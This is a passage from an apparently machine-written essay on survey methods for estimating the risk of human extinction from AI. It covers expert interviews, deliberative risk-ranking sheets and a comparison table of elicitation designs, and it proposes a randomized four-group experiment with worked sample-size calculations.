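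Discussion can produce estimates from people who would otherwise refuse to give any. Beard and colleagues report that when David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, many rejected the idea. Manheim challenged them to say why it was impossible and had them imagine what such a disease would be like. Afterwards, all but one accepted that it could happen, and their estimates agreed reasonably well. However, an interviewer who argues that a disaster is possible may also talk people into higher estimates. It would help to reveal this if a second interviewer pressed equally hard for reasons why people would survive.

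### Ranking risks after reading about them

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a method to help people set priorities among risks. Experts define the risks and describe each on a summary sheet with a standard layout. Members of the public or other groups then study the sheets and rank the risks. The researchers tested the method with 22 health and safety risks to students at an imaginary middle school.

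In Morgan, DeKay and colleagues' *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), 218 risk managers ranked a school's risks, once by judging each risk as a whole and once by building a ranking from separate attributes. The two rankings were reasonably consistent for both individuals and groups, so the participants do not seem to have been ordering the risks at random.

Using the sheets to compare AI with other hazards would address a weakness of ordinary lists, which leave respondents to guess how dangerous nuclear war and pandemics are. But the AI sheet needs a probability, and a figure of 0.4% may produce a different ranking from 3%. Giving both leaves readers to choose. Groups could instead rank the hazards once with each figure to see whether disagreement about the probability affects AI's priority. According to the EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, the sheets also take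 a great deal of labour to produce because the information on each risk needs intensive review.

The table shows which of the four tests each design allows researchers to apply.

| Design | Coherence | Irrelevant changes | Track record | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, then a list | Yes, if it asks for a total | Yes | No | If people explain changes |
| Random order | No | Yes, for groups | No | No |
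| Several answer formats | Yes | Yes | With known risks | No |
| Orders of magnitude | No | If the start varies | With known risks | No |
| Ratios to a known hazard | Yes | If the hazard varies | With known risks | Partly |
| Conditional steps | Yes | If the steps vary | For steps that resolve | Yes |
| RAND's scenarios | No numbers to check | No | No | Yes |
| Cooke's method | No | No | Yes | If experts write them down |
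| Risk ranking | Yes, for ranks | If the sheets vary | No | Yes |

No single design covers everything, but several are easy to combine. In one survey, researchers could ask about AI alone and then in a list, using two formats, for little more than the cost of asking once. Conditional steps and calibration questions take days of experts' time, so they better suit a small panel whose estimates a government plans to use.

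### The missing experiment

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a list of hazards changes estimates of AI risk by randomly assigning people to one of four groups. Two groups would judge AI alone, one using a percentage and the other using "1 in X". The other two would judge AI in a list with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, again with one format each. All four would use the same definition of extinction and the same date. None would be shown reference events such as lightning, because the earlier two-format survey introduced those at the same time as the new format.

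People in the list groups should read the whole list before answering, and the hazards should appear in random order. Those who judged AI alone could see the list afterwards and answer again, which would take little extra effort. Everyone should also estimate extinction from any cause at the end, so that researchers can check whether each person's answers are coherent.

The main analysis should use the logarithm of each estimate. On that scale, a fall from 3% to 0.3% counts the same as a fall from 0.03% to 0.003%, and a few people who answer 90% can't dominate the result. But zero has no logarithm, and about 13% of Americans gave AI exactly zero in Rethink Priorities' survey. Both formats should include a box for "no chance at all", and researchers should compare how many people tick it in each group. Otherwise, a list that turned many small estimates into zeros could seem to have raised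 the average, because the zeros would drop out of it.

The number of people needed depends on how much their answers vary. Suppose the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude and the researchers want to detect a difference of half an order, which is roughly a three-fold change, such as from 3% to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

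2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 / 0.5)² ≈ 251 people

Detecting a three-fold change with four groups would take about 1,004 people in total. Detecting a doubling would take about 693 per group. The assumed standard deviation of two orders of magnitude is a guess, and "1 in X" answers may vary more than percentages. With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, each group would need about 565 people to detect the three-fold change, so a small pilot study to estimate the standard deviation would be worthwhile.

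Testing whether the list has a different effect in each format takes more people, because it means comparing two differences. Under the original assumptions, detecting a gap of half an order of magnitude between the effects would require about 502 people in each of four groups, or 2,008 altogether. Rethink Priorities surveyed more people than that in June 2023.
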